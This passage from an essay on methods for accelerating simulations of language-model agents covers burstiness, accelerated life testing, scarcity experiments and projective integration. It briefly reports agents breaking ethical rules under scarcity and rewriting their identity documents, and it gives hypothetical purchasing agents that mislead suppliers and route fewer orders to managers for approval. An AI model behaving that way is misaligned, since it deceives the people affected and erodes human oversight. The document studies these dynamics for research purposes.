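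By the end, the characters are no longer free enough to be realistic, and the model is too complicated to be clear. The conversation can also have far too much influence. For example, Stony might buy the product because Novy falsely claims they both saw how well it worked. That remark would be one of thousands in a realistic year, but it is the only one here.

In the Bass model, a modeler who switches from yearly to monthly steps lowers the 4 percent chance to about 0.3 percent. Nothing ensures that a language model makes the same adjustment when its instructions say "a month has passed" instead of "a year has passed." If Stony agrees in one conversation out of ten with either instruction, monthly steps make the product spread about 12 times as fast. Experimenters can test for this by halving the step length and checking whether the simulated results on a given date stay the same.

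A simulation may get the overall pattern right even if its individuals are unrealistic. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model, in which segregated neighborhoods emerge from simple rules, and a version with language models that had the same outcome. The paper recommends limiting claims to qualitative patterns when the agents don't vary enough. Lack of variety is a common weakness, since language models tend to give the typical answer. Of the 21 simulation studies the paper reviewed, fewer than half measured how much the agents' behavior varied, and most of those found less variety than among people.

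This reply can support a claim that approval checks will loosen, but not that they will do so by the fourth month. Errors in simulated individual behavior may change the speed of a process without changing its direction, and a compressed calendar is supposed to show speed.

Another reply is to use long steps only for decisions that people make at long intervals. The firm makes one decision at each monthly review, so one simulated meeting represents it fairly. A manager's attention declines over thousands of glances, which a monthly prompt would have to compress into one answer. Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think language models suit simulations in which interactions unfold in natural time and a stable role matters more than long-term change.

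A modeler can also set the rate with a formula and use the language model only for what the agents say or choose. This brings back the rules the language model was meant to replace, as Zeng and colleagues would object, but that is a weakness only if the modeler wanted to learn the rate from the conversations.

### Why turn-based clocks miss bursts

People rarely act at regular intervals. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*, studied 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen from February 2020 to September 2023. They measured each volunteer's burstiness from the gaps between activities:

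burstiness = (standard deviation of the gaps − average gap) ÷ (standard deviation of the gaps + average gap)

Perfectly regular activity scores −1, events that occur independently at a constant rate score about 0, and short clusters of activity separated by long pauses score near 1. Of 24,234 volunteers with at least 50 activities, 66.8 percent met the paper's criteria for bursty timing, which include a score of at least 0.3.

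The bursts remained when the analysis covered only daytime hours, so daily routines didn't explain them. The bursts were stronger during the pandemic. For about 79 percent of the volunteers who showed bursts, each activity temporarily raised the chance of another, a pattern called self-excitation.

In a standard simulator, every agent gets a turn at each step and the model decides whether the agent acts. None of the simulated volunteers was bursty, and their median burstiness score was −0.14, which means their activity was slightly more regular than chance. Zhang, Tan and colleagues then added a timing rule fitted to the volunteering records. The rule raises an agent's chance of acting just after it has acted. The software calls the model only when the rule selects that agent, and the model still decides which task to join and whether to commit. With this rule, the median rose to about 0.37.

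That is above the 0.3 threshold but well below the median of about 0.65 in the records. The researchers also fitted the rule to the same kind of data they were trying to reproduce, so the result shows that a timing rule can work in a simulator but doesn't show that it predicts bursts elsewhere. Keeping the timing rule separate is still useful because experimenters can correct the timing without changing the model or its prompts.

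Bursts matter to the purchasing firm because people can review only so much in a day. Suppose a manager can read 60 orders a day and receives 500 over ten working days. If 50 arrive every day, she reads them all. If 300 arrive on one day and the other 200 are spread over the rest, she can't read 240 of the 300 that day. If the firm approves whatever she hasn't read by evening, nearly half of the 500 orders go through unread. A simulation that spreads each month's orders evenly would show no unread orders, even with the same total.

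### War games and human players

Backlund and Petersson also had one person run the vending machine, for comparison with the models. The person covered 67 simulated days in five hours, about 320 times faster than real time, and ended with $844, less than Sonnet's average but more than its worst run.

War games have long worked this way. Players take the roles of commanders or governments and announce their moves. Umpires then decide the results and advance the calendar. A turn can represent an hour of battle or several months of mobilization. In the 1974 board game *Rise and Decline of the Third Reich*, each turn covers three months, so players can fight all of the Second World War in Europe in about two dozen turns.

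Human players make moves that the designers didn't foresee. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid radio interception and sank much of the simulated American fleet with a surprise missile attack. The organizers restored the ships and continued the exercise. Schelling, who also ran war games, observed that a person cannot list the things that would never occur to him. A second person can suggest some of them, but a language model that tends toward typical answers is likely to suggest fewer.

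Players with real experience also know how their institution works. If the purchasing firm's own managers played six monthly reviews in one day, using reports from simulated agents, they might say that the finance department would never accept a new spending limit in December. They would also show which figures they check before renewing a design. The firm could repeat such a day only a few times, but it could run a simulation with models as players overnight as often as its budget allows.

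Human players don't live through the simulated months either. A player who loses an army in the third turn hasn't lost any real people, and players get twenty minutes to make a decision that a government would argue over for weeks. They also know when the game will end, so they may take risks on the last turn that no government would take in an ordinary month. In the firm's game, the manager would read the sixth monthly report about as carefully as the first, because she read the first that morning.

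## Speeding up a process by raising the pressure on it

A compressed calendar saves time by leaving things out, whereas an accelerated test makes a product age faster. Engineers expose samples to more heat, voltage or use than customers would, wait for failures, and use the results to estimate how long the product would last under normal conditions. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years.

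### How engineers turn weeks into years

The simplest method is to use the product more often. Half of the bearings in a certain washing machine fail within 12 years at 8 loads a week, and within about 10 months at 112 loads a week. The conversion assumes that the number of loads a bearing survives doesn't depend on the time between them. This assumption fails for a toaster that can't cool down between uses, because heat builds up. Running a purchasing agent's interactions back to back is the same method, and if the agent summarizes its notes every night, that step is something like the toaster's cooling period.

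The other main method is to raise a stress such as temperature. Many materials and electronic parts age through chemical reactions, which run faster when hot. The Arrhenius relationship, named after the chemist who found it in the late 1800s, gives the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = exp[E × 11,605 × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), which sets how strongly the process responds to heat, and 11,605 is a physical constant. For a part with an activation energy of 0.7 eV that normally runs at 55°C, a test at 125°C works out as follows:

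1. The two temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvins.
2. The difference between 1/328.15 and 1/398.15 is 0.000536.
3. Multiplying by 11,605 and by 0.7 gives 4.35.
4. The exponential of 4.35 is about 78.

A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore represents almost nine years of use. This estimate is sensitive to the activation energy. At 0.6 eV the factor would be 42 and the test would represent less than five years, while at 0.8 eV the factor would be 145 and the test would represent more than 16 years.

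The conversion depends on three conditions:

- The higher stress produces the same failures as normal use, only sooner. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, calls this true acceleration.
- Engineers know a law that links the stress to the rate, from physics or from long experience with similar products.
- They test at several stress levels and fit the law to the results. A single level would fit any law.

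Some companies skip the last condition and test a few units at one very high stress. If none fail, the companies may claim a certain level of reliability. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* points out that this claim depends on their assumptions about how stress affects failure.

Each kind of failure also has its own acceleration factor. Suppose that at 55°C, corrosion would destroy a part after 10 years (activation energy 0.5 eV) and a second process would destroy it after 100 years (1.0 eV). At 125°C, corrosion would take 163 days and the second process 73 days. Every part in the test would therefore fail from the second process, which customers would never see because corrosion would destroy their parts first.

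### When a higher stress causes a different failure

Escobar and Meeker describe a test of insulation for electromagnets that were expected to run at 50 kilovolts per millimeter. Engineers tested it at five higher levels, from about 100 to 361. At the lower four, the lifetimes fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales. At the highest they did not, because a new kind of failure had appeared. Insulation engineers thought the likely cause was a build-up of heat that hardly mattered at lower voltages. Escobar and Meeker left the highest level out when they fitted the line.

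The same thing happened with a light-emitting diode at the most severe combination of heat and current. When engineers initially included those results, they got physically impossible estimates of the diode's life in normal use. In both cases, results at the other stress levels revealed the problem. A test at only the highest level would have produced a lifetime estimate with no sign that it was wrong.

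Escobar and Meeker quote a 1991 comment by R. A. Evans that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable" but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination". This is a warning rather than a fixed limit, since the Arrhenius example reaches 78. The purchasing firm's six-hour run would need a factor of 100 even after skipping idle time. Evans also argued that an accelerated test isn't justified just because it is the only one available. Researchers with no other way to study an agent's fourth month face the temptation to justify accelerated tests on that basis.

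Engineers also use high stress to find weak points, without converting the results into years of normal use. They then have to work out whether each failure could happen normally. One company made a costly effort to remove a failure that only the high stress could cause.

### Candidate pressures for agents

To speed up a slow change in agents, experimenters need a pressure that deployed agents also experience at a lower level. The purchasing agent has a budget and a monthly review, but it never faces a shortage of drinking water. The table lists five candidate pressures and the closest evidence for a law relating each one to the speed of change.

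| Pressure | What it might speed up | Closest evidence for a law |
|---|---|---|
| Resource scarcity | rule-breaking, changes of persona | experiments at several levels, mostly with one run each |
| Contact rate | spread of habits and errors between agents | *Project Sid*'s joke religion, followed in a single run |
| Reward pressure | learning the wrong lesson from success | a 100-round customer service simulation, with one kind of customer |
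| Copying errors | loss of details from notes | AgingBench's comparison of memory designs, which are not levels of one pressure |
| Share of synthetic training data | loss of variety, drift in style | a formula for a bell curve, and small experiments with several shares |

**Synthetic data** comes closest to having a law. In Turgeman and Tirer's Gaussian model, when the synthetic share of each new batch, a, is above one half, halving the error takes 2^(1/(2 − 2a)) times as much data. Below one half, it always takes twice as much. An experimenter who fitted the formula at 65, 90 and 99 percent and applied it to a 30 percent share would predict 1.6 times as much, which is less than the twofold increase needed with real data alone. The law changes at one half, and the experimenter could not detect this from the results at higher shares.

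Experimenters need a law for **reward pressure** because the speed-up depends on the mechanism. Suppose they raise the rate of misleading rewards from the earlier one in 5,000 interactions to one in 50. The agent's behavior would change 100 times sooner if a single misleading reward is enough to change it, and almost 10,000 times sooner if it takes two in a row. Testing a second rate would distinguish the two cases. At one in 100, the average wait would be twice as long as at one in 50 if a single reward is enough, and roughly four times as long if it takes two in a row.

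Copying errors in agent files are too rare to accelerate, but notes lose details when a model rewrites them. If the losses are random, 50 rewrites that each lose 2 percent of the remaining details leave about as much as 100 rewrites that each lose 1 percent. But raising the rate of random losses would not reproduce losses from a length limit, which cut a skincare brand from one AgingBench summary.

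Doubling the contact rate, the number of conversations agents have in a given time, might at first make a habit spread twice as fast. This relationship would fail once agents received more messages than fit in their contexts, because they would stop seeing some of them.

### What scarcity does to agents

Scarcity is easy to increase in a simulated world, and several experiments have done so. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid, where they could gather food, trade and fight. Each agent lost a fixed amount of food each turn, called upkeep, and died when it ran out. Each game ended after 60 turns, or earlier if only one agent remained.

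| Upkeep | Trades | Turns | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 60 | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks at medium pressure, as human performance does in the psychological law named in the paper's title. This is true of the total number of trades, but an accelerated test depends on the rate of trading. Agents under the highest pressure traded twice as often per turn as those under the lowest (last column). They made fewer trades in total because the game ended early. Most pressure levels were run only once, so the rises and falls between the lowest and highest levels may be due to chance.

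Earlier runs with an upkeep of 8 to 15 ended within 5 to 12 turns, and agents spent 56 to 68 percent of their actions moving. At an upkeep of 15, agents made no trades. The amount of food on the grid also varied across these runs, but they seem to resemble the insulation tests at the highest voltage, where the stress had started a different process.

The response to scarcity also depends on the model. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared models under scarce, moderate and abundant resources and found that some rarely broke the ethical rules, while others broke them up to 36 times per simulation, even when resources were abundant. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents using GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring. *The Energy Society* (2026) made each agent's survival depend on how many tokens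 it used, which is closer to a real company's concerns. It found that agents with smaller models coped unexpectedly well with scarcity.

Researchers would therefore have to fit a law for scarcity to each model separately. An acceleration factor measured on one model might not apply to the next model the provider releases.

### MicroVerse

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents under survival pressure rewrite their own identities. The study placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert. Each agent has two identity documents, which begin as identical lists of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One document never changes, and the agent can edit the other during reflection. As in Smallville, an importance threshold triggers reflection.

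The characters range from deeply helpful to ruthless. In every tick, or time step, each agent chooses one action, such as moving, trading or attacking, and loses some water. It dies when its water runs out. The main experiment set the loss at 1, 2 or 3 units per tick, with three runs of up to 300 ticks at each level.

Across the nine runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries to their documents, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection prompt does not mention self-deception, but it shows the agent both documents and asks whether it has changed, which may encourage this kind of confession.

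Ng and colleagues give detailed results by water cost for one of the three sets of runs:

| Water cost per tick | Survivors out of 25 | Agents whose boundaries changed | Earliest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | tick 45 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | tick 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | tick 11 |

Higher pressure made the first identity change happen earlier but reduced the number of agents that changed, probably because many died before they could reflect. One character, Hale, died before reflecting in six of the nine runs and rewrote its identity five times in another. Whether pressure speeds up identity change therefore depends on whether a researcher counts changes or measures the time to the first one, and deaths distort both measures.

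The experiment tested the prediction that scarcity would erode moral boundaries. In these runs, no group of characters ended with fewer boundaries than it started with. The ruthless characters gained nine at the lowest water cost, but after Ng and colleagues merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the number of boundaries that protect others had risen by only one. An agent also doesn't necessarily act on a boundary written in a document.

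A smaller experiment comes closer to an accelerated test. It kept the water cost at 2 and varied the reflection threshold, with one 40-tick run per level. Five agents revised their identities at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. If the rate were inversely proportional to the threshold, five revisions at 40 would imply about 2.5 at 80 and 1.3 at 150. The results fit that relationship, but with only eight revisions in total, they would fit many others too. The ruthless characters gained two protective boundaries at 40, two at 80 and none at 150.

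### Missing control runs

Ng and colleagues list the comparisons they have not yet made:

- agents without an assigned character, to show what the model and the desert setting produce alone
- a world with plenty of water or nothing to do, to show how often agents rewrite their identities without pressure
- a reflection prompt that doesn't show the original document, to test whether seeing both versions invites change
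- more runs of the same condition, to measure how much results vary by chance.

The most important omission for an accelerated test is a world without pressure, which would correspond to normal use. The lowest water cost can't stand in for it, because 22 agents died in the run shown above even though the desert supplied about 37 units of water per tick and the agents used 25. Without a normal level, the results can't be converted back to normal use.

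MicroVerse's designers also predict that a sudden shock will remove moral boundaries that would survive a gradual increase in pressure, but they have not tested this. If they are right, this will limit what accelerated tests of agents can show in general, because these tests also raise the pressure suddenly.

A similar problem arises with paint and plastics, which sunlight damages. Engineers often assume that the damage depends only on the total dose of ultraviolet light, but some materials age less than five times as fast under five times the light. In 73 days, mirrors that concentrate sunlight fivefold give those materials a year's dose but do less than a year's damage.

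The purchasing firm could test the prediction by cutting one group of agents' budget by 12 percent on the first day and another group's by 2 percent a month for six months. Both groups would then work under the same final budget long enough to show whether they behave differently. If a difference persisted, no single acceleration factor could represent the gradual cut.

### The one-route test

Engineering practice suggests a way to check whether pressure speeds up an agent's development or sends it somewhere else. If the process is the same at every pressure, agents pass through the same states in the same order and only the speed differs:

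state after n interactions at high pressure = state after (acceleration factor × n) interactions at normal pressure

An experiment to test this would have five steps:

1. Choose one pressure that deployed agents face, and at least four levels of it, with the lowest as close to normal as the budget allows.
2. Run many agents at each level, with different random seeds.
3. Measure at least two kinds of behavior at fixed intervals, including for agents that have failed or stopped.
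4. Plot the behaviors against each other, leaving out time. If the levels share a route, their curves lie on top of each other.
5. Fit a law to the speeds, use it to predict the speed at a level left out of the fitting, and run that level to check.

Suppose the firm tests budget cuts. It tracks the share of orders that agents pass to a manager, which starts at 20 percent, and the share of messages that mislead suppliers. The results might look like this:

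| Budget cut | Interactions until 15% of orders go to a manager | Interactions until 10% do | Misleading messages at those two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2% and 4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2% and 4% |
| 20% | 500 | 1,250 | 2% and 4% |
| 40% | 100 | 150 | 12% and 30% |

At the first three levels, the agents change in the same way, and doubling the cut doubles the speed of the change. Agents with a 40 percent cut change differently, with far more deception at the same rate of approvals. The firm should leave that level out of the fit, though it may still reveal a weakness worth fixing. For a normal cut of 1 percent, the law predicts that the share of orders passed to a manager will fall to 15 percent after 10,000 interactions (day 50) and to 10 percent after 25,000 (day 125).

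Measuring only approvals would make the test much weaker, because the 40 percent level would look like a faster version of the others. The same applies to failures that happen once, such as the first unreasonable refund. NIST notes that under true acceleration, plots of failure times from different stress levels run roughly parallel. If failures cluster tightly at high pressure but scatter widely at low pressure, the cause has probably changed. The precision of this comparison depends on the number of failures, not the number of agents, so a researcher learns less from 1,000 agents with two failures than from ten agents with five.

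Part of this test has already been run on retraining. Adding human text to the pool shared by eight models slowed their drift without much changing its direction, though there was only one run for each share of human text.

Even if the law passes at high pressure, it may not hold at normal pressure. Metal parts that repeatedly heat and cool may suffer almost no damage if the temperature swings are small enough, and agents might likewise ignore a 1 percent budget cut. In the example, if the share of orders passed to a manager falls steadily, the law predicts a drop from 20 to about 19 percent after 2,000 interactions under normal pressure. Detecting a difference that small takes about 25,000 independent orders in each group. A set of 200 agents can produce that many in 125 interactions each, so the check needs many agents but only a short part of the 180 days.

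## Models that treat fast and slow processes separately

An accelerated test changes the conditions that agents work under. A modeler can instead keep conditions normal, simulate a small part of the period in detail, and calculate the slow change over the rest. The calculation depends on timescale separation, meaning that fast variables settle before slow ones have moved noticeably.

The replicator equation for competing agent designs models the slow process directly, since it condenses a month of purchases into one growth factor per design. It is harder to get such a number from a simulation when nobody knows the equation for the slow process.

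### The averaging principle

Suppose the purchasing firm's staff and agents share a knowledge base of notes on suppliers, and x is the share of notes that agents wrote, which starts at 0. Agents replace human-written notes at a rate of 3 percent a day during busy hours and 0.5 percent a day during quiet ones. Busy and quiet spells each last a few hours, while x changes over months.

A modeler can ignore the individual spells. If the agents are busy 20 percent of the time, the average rate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1 percent a day, which gives an equation for the slow variable alone:

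dx/dt = (1 − x)/100

Its solution is x = 1 − e^(−t/100), with t in days. Agents have written half of the notes after 69 days and 83 percent after 180.

This calculation applies the averaging principle. *Averaging principle and normal deviations for multiscale stochastic systems* (2020) gives the intuition behind it: the slow variable is practically constant while the fast one settles, and by the time the slow one has moved noticeably, the fast one has almost reached its steady pattern. In general, a modeler would:

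1. Hold the slow variable at one value.
2. Run the fast variable until the share of time it spends in each state stops changing.
3. Average the slow variable's rate of change over those states.
4. Repeat at other values of the slow variable.

The last step matters if the agents' workload depends on the knowledge base. If the agents were busy 40 percent of the time once most notes were theirs, the rate would rise to 1.5 percent a day. The principle also requires the fast variable to have only one steady pattern for each value of the slow variable. Even then, the real share fluctuates around the calculated path because some days have more busy hours than others.

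### How projective integration works

In practice, nobody knows the rate of 1 percent or the form of the equation. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, propose measuring the rate with short simulations whenever the calculation needs it. They call the approach "equation-free" because the modeler never writes the slow equation down. Projective integration is its method for moving forward in time. Applied to the knowledge base, it would work like this:

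1. Choose the slow variables, here only x.
2. Set up a detailed simulation that matches the current value of x, with a knowledge base containing that share of agent-written notes and agents to use it.
3. Run the simulation for a short burst.
4. Ignore the first part of the burst, while the artificial starting state settles. Kevrekidis and colleagues call this "healing."
5. Measure x at two moments near the end.
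6. Divide the difference by the time between them to get the slope.
7. Jump ahead by adding the slope times the length of the jump to x.
8. Set up a new simulation at the new value of x and repeat.

Settling matters because the jump also multiplies any temporary change included in the slope. Suppose newly started agents tidy the notes in their first hours, which adds 0.02 to x once. A slope measured over the whole first day would be 0.03 per day instead of 0.01, and a 20-day jump would add 0.6 to x instead of 0.2.

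A slightly longer burst removes most of this error. If half of the disturbance disappears every hour, about a thousandth of it remains after ten hours. Measuring the slope over the last hour and then jumping 20 days, or 480 hours, would still produce an error nearly half the size of the original disturbance. After a 20-hour burst, the error would be less than a thousandth of the original disturbance, because the disturbance shrinks exponentially while the jump multiplies what remains by a fixed number.

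Treating fast and slow processes separately can greatly reduce computation when their speeds differ widely. Maclean, Bunder and Roberts (2020), in *A toolbox of Equation-Free functions in Matlab/Octave for efficient system level simulation*, solve a pair of equations in which one variable adjusts about 100,000 times faster than the other changes. Projective integration needed 0.6 percent as many calculations as a standard solver, and the results differed by about two millionths.

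The method has also worked on simulated agents that follow fixed rules. *On the acceleration of spatially distributed agent-based computations* (Liu, Samaey and colleagues, 2014) applies it to a model of a financial market. Each trader's state is a number between −1 and 1. Good news raises it, bad news lowers it, and it drifts back toward 0 as the trader forgets. A trader buys when the number reaches 1 and sells when it reaches −1, and heavy buying by others makes good news arrive more often. The simulation typically had to cover only 10 percent of the time and 20 percent of the range of states.

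These methods don't correct a bad simulation. Maclean and colleagues start from a simulation that is "detailed and trustworthy," and Kevrekidis and colleagues point out that their method would extract the consequences of incorrect physics as efficiently as those of correct physics. For example, if a simulated manager never tires of reading orders, no burst of the simulation will show the effects of fatigue.

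### A worked example

Start the knowledge base at x = 0 and run a one-day burst. The share reaches 0.00995, and the slope at the end of the day is 0.0099 per day. A 20-day jump then gives:

0.00995 + 20 × 0.0099 = 0.208

The exact value on day 21 is 0.189. The projection is too high because the jump holds the slope constant, while the actual slope falls as fewer human-written notes remain. The jump also multiplies any error in the slope by 20. If the burst had given a slope of 0.011, the result would have been 0.230.

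Shorter jumps reduce the overshoot but require more bursts. The table repeats the procedure until day 180, when the exact share is 0.835.

| One-day burst followed by a jump of | Days simulated in detail | Projected share on day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 18 | 0.847 |
| 19 days | 9 | 0.863 |
| 59 days | 3 | 0.933 |
| 179 days | 1 | 1.78 |

Nine days of detailed simulation come within three percentage points of the exact share. The share in the last row is impossible because it exceeds 1. An experimenter who didn't know the exact answer could detect the problem in the other rows by halving the jump and checking whether the projection changes.

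Impossible values can also appear when the system as a whole is steady. *Time-Dilation Methods for Extreme Multiscale Timestepping Problems* (2025) describes physical systems in a steady state where large amounts of matter flow through every small region. Extrapolating the flow in a single region can produce a negative density. Similarly, a firm's total number of open orders might be steady while one agent with 50 open orders closes five a day. A 20-day jump at that rate would leave the agent with −50 orders.

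### The dispute over noise and restarting

In *Some Critical Issues for the "Equation-Free" Approach to Multiscale Modeling* (2008), the mathematicians Weinan E and Eric Vanden-Eijnden argue that these tools fall far short of their aims. They find the general philosophy attractive but see severe limits in the specific methods. E had helped develop a competing approach, and the two acknowledge in the note that they disagree substantially with the equation-free developers about what the method is.

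One objection to extrapolating from a short simulation is that it amplifies randomness. Suppose the knowledge base has 1,000 notes, and agents replace about 10 of them in a simulated one-day burst, with a standard deviation of 3. Extending that day's change to 21 days gives 209 replaced notes, with a standard deviation of 66. A detailed simulation of all 21 days would give 189, with a standard deviation of 12, about a fifth as large. Measuring the slope over only the last hour of the burst would be worse, because agents replace fewer than one note an hour on average. If they replaced one in that hour, the projected share of notes replaced would be 0.49, and if they replaced none, it would be 0.01.

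Averaging many bursts reduces the noise, but at a price. E and Vanden-Eijnden show that in the simplest case, the projection has the right amount of randomness only if

number of copies × length of burst = length of jump

The total amount of simulation is then about the same as if the experimenters had never jumped ahead. Noise overwhelms the result if they run fewer copies, while running many more removes the random variation, so the projection would show the average firm but not how much firms differ. In the knowledge-base example, matching the random variation takes 28 one-day bursts, more than the 21 days they replace.

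This objection is strong against claims about saving computation, but much weaker when the constraint is wall-clock time, because the 28 copies can run at the same time. At one minute per interaction, the firm's 200 daily interactions per agent take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so all 28 bursts would finish in that time, while simulating 21 days in sequence would take 70 hours. At the prices used earlier, the bursts would cost $11,200 and the full simulation $8,400. Noise also matters less for large quantities. With a million notes instead of 1,000, a single burst would estimate the share on day 21 with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

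E and Vanden-Eijnden's other objection is that after each jump the modeler has to fill in the details that the slow variables leave out, and the right way to do this can depend on the unknown slow equation. In their examples, which follow a quantity spread along a line, a simple way of filling in the details works when the quantity spreads out like heat. The same method makes the calculation unstable when the quantity travels in one direction, and for a third equation it predicts no change.

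A modeler can instead assume the form of the slow equation and use bursts only to measure the missing number. If the modeler assumes that agents replace a constant fraction of the remaining human notes, the one-day burst gives a rate of 1 percent per day, and the equation gives the exact value of 0.189 on day 21. E's heterogeneous multiscale method uses this idea. The approach loses its advantage if the assumed form is wrong, for example because agents write faster as the knowledge base improves.

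### Later answers to the objections

Sieber, Marschler and Starke (2017), in *Convergence of Equation-Free Methods in the Case of Finite Time Scale Separation*, solve part of the restarting problem. Their method compares two runs that both include the settling period, so that its effect cancels. Suppose settling adds 0.02 to x in the first day, and agents also add 0.01 a day through ordinary work:

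1. A two-day run that starts from x = 0 ends at 0.04.
2. The modeler looks for a starting value from which a one-day run also ends at 0.04. That value is 0.01.
3. The slow change in one day is therefore 0.01, with the effect of settling removed.

Sieber and colleagues prove that the result converges to the true slow path as the settling period gets longer. Earlier proofs required a very large gap between fast and slow rates, but theirs needs only some gap. The proof applies to systems without randomness, and they say the mathematical results for random systems are weaker. However, they demonstrate the method on a random system whose fast variables settle only twice as quickly as its slow ones.

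Other researchers have tried to produce better starting states. *Generative Learning for Slow Manifolds and Bifurcation Diagrams* (2025) trains a generative model, like those that produce images, to generate detailed states that match a given slow state and need no settling. *Next Generation Equation-Free Multiscale Modelling of Crowd Dynamics via Machine Learning* (2025) learns a reduced model from detailed simulations of pedestrians. Both approaches need realistic detailed states to learn from, which for an agent in its fourth month of service would mean saved memories from deployments that have lasted that long.

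### Why language-model agents are harder

No published work seems to use projective integration with agents built on language models. Karmakar and Dalal (2026), in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling*, list applications including bacteria, moving animal groups, disease transmission and power grids, but no language models. Several features of these agents make the method hard to apply.

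It is not clear which variables are slow. The share of agent-written notes is easy to measure, but the future of the knowledge base may depend more on how many notes contradict each other or which supplier they favor. Searching for the missing variables one at a time can fail. E and Vanden-Eijnden give the example of a function that depends on its first and hundredth variables but on none in between. A search that adds variables in order would probably stop after the first. Experimenters can test a proposed list by setting up two groups of simulations with the same slow variables but different details. If the groups still differ by more than chance after the runs settle, the list is incomplete.

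Many histories also fit the same slow state. A trader in the market model is one number, so it is easy to set up. A purchasing agent on day 120 has a memory built from 24,000 interactions, and an experimenter who starts the simulation there has to invent that memory. Simulating each agent accurately isn't enough either. *Bias Cascade* (2026) shows mathematically that a simulation can match every person's probability of each action and still get the group outcome wrong, because it may miss how people respond to each other. Two purchasing agents that each choose supplier A half the time and supplier B the other half will agree in half of all cases if they choose independently. If one copies the other, they always agree, and the firm depends on one supplier at a time.

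The fast part may never settle. Taillandier and colleagues describe the behavior of language-model agents as non-stationary because it depends on accumulating text and on summaries of earlier summaries. They suggest that an agent's persona starts to fade once its history no longer fits uncompressed in the context. If this hypothesis is correct, memory belongs among the slow variables, and the modeler would need a measure of it that is simple enough to extrapolate.

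When a fast process can settle in more than one way, the averaged equation becomes random, as Goddard, Ottobre and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Study of Slow-Fast Dynamics*. For example, the firm's agents might quickly adopt one of two habits with equal probability. They may update notes after every order, which replaces 2 percent of the human-written notes per day, or only after a problem, which replaces 0.5 percent.

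| Habit | Share of agent-written notes after 100 days |
|---|---|
| Update after every order | 86% |
| Update after a problem | 39% |
| Average of the two rates | 71% |

No firm would follow the average path. Projective integration could make the mistake worse by setting up new agents after every jump, since they might adopt the other habit. The modeler would have to treat the habit as a slow variable and carry it across each jump.

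Finding such forks takes repeated runs from the same starting point. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) ran eight parallel worlds for each strength of social influence, with 13 populations of language-model agents, and measured how far the worlds diverged as recommendations accumulated. Early values depended heavily on a few individual choices, so a slope estimated from the first hours of a group's life may be unreliable. Agents' behavior also depends on how much history they can see. In *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025), agents under simple conditions partly converged to the outcome that economic theory predicts, but departed from it once they could see past outcomes.

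### Tipping points

A straight-line jump cannot predict a sudden change. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) let groups of agents agree on a name, then added a committed minority that always used another one. The minority had only a limited effect until it reached a critical size, at which point the whole population switched. The critical share depended on the model and the names, ranging from 2 percent in one case with Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 67 percent in one with Llama-2-70b-Chat.

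Suppose 1 percent of the purchasing firm's agents insist on a new way of recording prices, their share grows by one percentage point a day, and the rest switch when it reaches 10 percent, on day 9. A one-day burst would end with the share at 2 percent, and a 20-day jump would then project it to 22 percent. The switch would appear only in the next burst, 12 days late, and the projection would have used the old convention's rates for those 12 days. If the threshold were 67 percent, the switch would come on day 66, and earlier bursts would show little sign of it.

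Equation-free methods can search for a threshold directly. Kevrekidis and colleagues look for resting states, which are values of the slow variable that a short burst of simulation leaves unchanged. Some are unstable, meaning that a simulation started slightly to either side moves away. A tipping point of this kind is an unstable resting state, so an ordinary simulation would almost never stay near it long enough to reveal it. *Tasks Makyth Models* (2023) takes a related approach, fitting simpler learned models to agent-based simulations that have tipping points.

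The same search can find where a slow process ends without simulating every step. In the earlier pricing example, repeated retraining takes 22 rounds to come within $4 of the stable forecast, but one round from each of two starting forecasts is enough to find it. A forecast of $60 leads to $64, and one of $70 leads to $73. On a straight line through these two results, a forecast of $100 leads to $100, so that is the stable forecast.

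This shortcut also multiplies errors. If both measured results were 50 cents too high, the estimated stable price would be $105. The shortcut doesn't estimate how many months the firm would take to reach the stable price.

### When retraining happens every few hours

Whether fast and slow processes can be separated depends on how people operate the system as well as on the agents. In the pricing example, if the provider retrains every 90 days, suppliers who move a fifth of the way toward their eventual quotes every five hours finish adjusting long before the next version arrives. The modeler can then treat their quotes as fast and keep only the forecast as a slow variable.

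If the provider retrains every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding agent, the weights change before the suppliers' reactions have settled. A model that averages over those reactions then predicts 4.6 days for a change that takes 24. Fitting it more carefully wouldn't help, because the forecast no longer determines the quotes, so the modeler has to track both the forecast and the quotes.

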